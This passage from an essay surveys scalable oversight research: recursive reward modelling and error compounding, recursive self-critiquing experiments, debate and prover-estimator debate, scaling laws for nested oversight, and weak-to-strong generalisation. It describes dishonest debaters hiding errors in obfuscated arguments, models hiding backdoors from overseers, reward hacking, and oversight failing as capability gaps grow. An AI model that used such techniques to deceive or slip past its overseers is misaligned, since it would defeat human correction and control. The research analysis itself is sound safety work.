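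The scheme depends on each assistant's task being simpler than the task it helps to judge, and on the list of things to assess being complete. If nobody assesses whether the plot is original, training may push originality up or down. Leike and colleagues suggest that A₂ could propose the list and A₁ could criticise it by naming what it leaves out. But to name an omission, A₁ has to come up with the missing item, which models do less reliably than judging items they are shown.

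With each added level, the person does a smaller share of the work and relies more on the assistants. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company where each manager evaluates only their own staff, yet the company can do things that no single person could evaluate. They left open whether mistakes at one level would lead to larger ones at the next.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose each level works with probability p, and the final verdict is correct only if every level works. With n independent levels, the chance of a correct verdict is pⁿ.

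| Reliability of each level | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

This is too pessimistic if a level can repair mistakes it inherits. Let m be the chance that a level spoils sound input and c the chance that it corrects faulty input. If a share e of the input is wrong, the share of the output that is wrong is

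e · (1 − c) + (1 − e) · m,

and over many levels this settles at m / (m + c). When m is 5% and c is 50%, errors level off at about 9%, however long the chain. When c is only 1%, 38% of verdicts are wrong after ten levels, hardly better than the 40% with no correction at all.

Errors therefore stay low only if each level repairs inherited mistakes much more often than it makes new ones. Leike and colleagues suggest using ensembles of models, or training models to look for such mistakes. They argue that if the errors can be bounded, one could use an argument like mathematical induction to show that the whole chain is aligned. But they also say that the models at different levels might be copies of one another. Copies tend to miss the same mistakes, and for those mistakes c could be close to zero.

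### Is a critique of a critique easier to judge?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer. They use "critique" more broadly than usual. Their critic reads two answers to a question, compares them and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two such critiques, then gives its own answer, and a third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques.

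Wen and colleagues first had people judge other people's work. The participants were 32 graduates, and each test had 64 multiple-choice questions. Each second-level critique builds on the work of four other people, so it should do better than one person's answer even if critiques don't help. The researchers therefore compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

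| Test | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

A simple vote among answers accounts for most of the large rise from the first column to the last. Second-level critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by 1.6 points on average, or one question in 64. On the two tests that included them, third-level critiques beat a vote among second-level critiques by two or three questions. Participants became more confident at the second level, and on four of the five tests they also worked faster.

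The next experiment was closer to scalable oversight. The same people judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models on harder mathematics and English questions, which the models answered better than the people did. The models wrote the answers and the critiques, and a person gave the final answer.

| Model and test | Person alone | Reads answers | Also reads critiques | Also reads second-level critiques |
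|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| 72B, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| 7B, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| 72B, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Average | 39.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 64.1 |

People who read two of a model's answers scored 2 to 7 points higher than the model, so they weren't just copying it. Reading critiques as well added about two points on average. Critiques of those critiques added nothing further, and in three of the four cases they lowered accuracy, though only by one to three questions. The results are encouraging, as Wen and colleagues say, about people's ability to judge a stronger model's answers, but they give little reason to add more levels of critique.

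When models did all the judging, critiques at any level mostly failed to improve on the first answers. Wen and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 14B critic was right 98% of the time when both answers it had read were right, 56% of the time when only one was right, which is little better than chance, and 1% of the time when both were wrong. The figures for second- and third-level critiques were almost the same. These are small, old models, and newer ones are probably better at choosing between a right and a wrong answer. The case where both answers are wrong is more worrying, because that is when a chain of critics most needs to correct an earlier mistake.

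### Debate as a chain of critiques

In Wen and colleagues' scheme, the amount to read grows with each level. A debate can instead give the person less to read, because each reply narrows the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large code change that one model writes and another reviews.

1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
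2. The programmer traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The programmer cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the one documented.

A person can settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program. Further rounds added almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but they should help more when the first critique is too hard to judge.

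At every step, though, the reviewer has to know where to look next. A debater can exploit this by making an argument whose error nobody can find.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem in which someone gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters may know that the argument contains an error, but neither can work out which step is wrong, so the honest critic can't point to the error.

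In the standard example, x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors with an ordinary computer, and some widely used encryption depends on this. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false. The critic picks a range, the debater splits it into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats. A critic who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the range with the factor in all of the first six rounds. If the critic ever picks a range without the factor, the person judging the final step finds nothing wrong with it.

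In this example the critic could show the judge the result of the fast test. A dispute about an economic forecast or a research plan may have no such test. The critic could then only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who ignores such complaints will accept obfuscated arguments, but one who believes them will also reject sound arguments that are long and hard to check.

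Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose spontaneously in earlier experiments, so training might tend to produce it. Doubly-efficient debate, proposed in 2023, avoids it by making the debater write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. For the program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, which would lose much of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

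Later experiments have done little to show how common the problem is. Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, commented that studies of scalable oversight since then have been too underpowered to detect it. Its absence from their results is therefore weak evidence that it has gone away.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by asking the critic, called Bob, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than to find the error. Alice, who made the argument, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

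1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely "yes" is. Alice earns a small reward that is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim. Alice gains if it has moved in the direction she predicted and loses if it has moved the other way, in proportion to the size of the move.
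4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it, with higher stakes each time.
5. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces Bob's new probability.

In the example about primes, Bob runs the fast test and gives "x is prime" a probability of zero. When Alice lists her ten ranges, he replies that exactly one of them contains a factor and that he has no idea which. Each of her ten statements then has a 90% chance of being true, although they can't all be true, so Bob is consistent and Alice gains nothing. Suppose she picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and a person can check that range directly. She gains 0.1 if the statement is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gets

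0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice can earn more only if she knows something about the ranges that is missing from Bob's estimates. If neither of them can find the error, hiding it earns her nothing.

The theorem has two parts. They use a number ρ, which measures how delicate the argument is, and d, the depth of the debate.

- If Alice tells the truth, can answer every subclaim and has an argument that isn't too delicate, she can expect to earn at least 1 / ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
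- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power can keep her average earnings to at most a / ρ^(d+1) + η. Here a is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

Together they mean that Alice does best by answering correctly. Developers could also tell from her average earnings whether training had worked.

### What the guarantee requires

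Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ · ε probability of being overturned whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being overturned. Their example is a conclusion supported by a majority of scientific studies. If 8 of 12 trials find that a drug works, overturning two of those eight at random always removes the majority. Each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all hold, overturning one step at random always breaks the proof. Each step has a one-in-ten chance of being overturned, so ρ is 10.

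The guarantee therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than it suits proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument. If the only argument Alice can find for a claim is delicate, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities, even though the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check.

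Bob's computation also limits the protocol. It grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and reaches about a billion when q is 10, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. But the protocol saves effort over following the argument at random only if ρ is much smaller than q. It may be hard to find arguments that have few parts and hardly depend on any of them.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the correct answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to rely on training to find a similar strategy. The theorem assumes the person's verdict in the last round is correct, and its guarantee holds on average rather than for any particular question. Three of the co-authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. Nobody appears to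 have trained language models with the protocol yet.

Solving obfuscated arguments would not be enough by itself for debate to give a model the right objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of several requirements, which also include good human input and guarantees that training explores enough different behaviour.

### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

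The theory assumes that Bob can keep up with Alice. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game and rate the players with Elo scores, which chess players also use. In the usual Elo formula, the weaker player wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the difference between the two ratings. The weaker player wins 24% of games at a difference of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

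A model's rating in an oversight game can differ from its rating for general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that the game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play sensibly, rises linearly with general ability, then flattens again once the model has mastered the game. They tested this on a version of Nim and then fitted it to four other games. Of these, Backdoor Code is the closest to a critic's work, because one side hides a vulnerability in a program and the other tries to find it.

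Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated these success rates:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a party game about spotting liars) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

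The rates fall further for stronger systems. Even in Debate, oversight fails almost half the time.

Taking smaller steps helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer a 300-point advantage, and game ratings rise one for one with general ability. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 64% of the time and both succeed 41%. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33%.

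These games are simplified, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. A developer can also run several checks on a system, whereas a game has one result. But the large differences between games suggest that a developer can't use good results from one kind of oversight to predict how well another will work.

### Asking less of the overseer

A different approach accepts that the overseer will make mistakes and hopes that the strong model won't copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on labels written by a weak one and measured

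performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This took an extra term in the training objective that let the student keep confident opinions that contradicted its labels. The results were much weaker for predicting which answers people prefer, the task most like training a reward model.

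Here the overseer only supplies imperfect labels, without having to follow an argument or check a critique, and the strong model has to work out what the overseer meant by them. This can succeed if the strong model already has the right concept and the overseer's mistakes look like noise. It is less likely to succeed if the mistakes follow a pattern that the strong model can learn, and people's mistakes may be especially easy to learn for a model trained on vast amounts of human writing. As *Super(ficial)-alignment* found, some of the strong model's own mistakes may also occur where the overseer can't notice them.

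Developers could use critics to improve the labels on problems people can nearly judge, and rely on generalisation for harder ones. They would still need a way to check whether the answers to the harder problems were right.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

People disagree deeply about how much to expect from such methods. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving is chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation, and previously worked at the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by stating beliefs they expected each other to reject, and each held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed with the other's. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman systems is probably beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors",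 and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

A theorem about debate can't settle Yudkowsky's claim, which is partly about institutions. A company could have a sound protocol and not use it, or use it on problems where its assumptions fail and not notice. Irving's own paper on prover-estimator debate describes the method as one possible component of a larger strategy and concedes that the overall safety case still has many holes.

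Experiments could narrow at least the disagreement over whether the protocols work. In the comment on earlier studies, Irving hopes for more debates with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. If people reliably reached the right verdict even when a debater tried to hide an error, that would support Irving's approach, while frequent failures would count against it. Neither result would show what happens with systems far more capable than those in the experiment.

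Paul Christiano, who helped propose both debate and iterated amplification, expects more from these methods in the short run than in the long run. In *Paul Christiano*, a summary of a November 2026 interview, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution as they rapidly improve. People would then have to judge whether that solution was sound, and Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in alignment research to go undetected.
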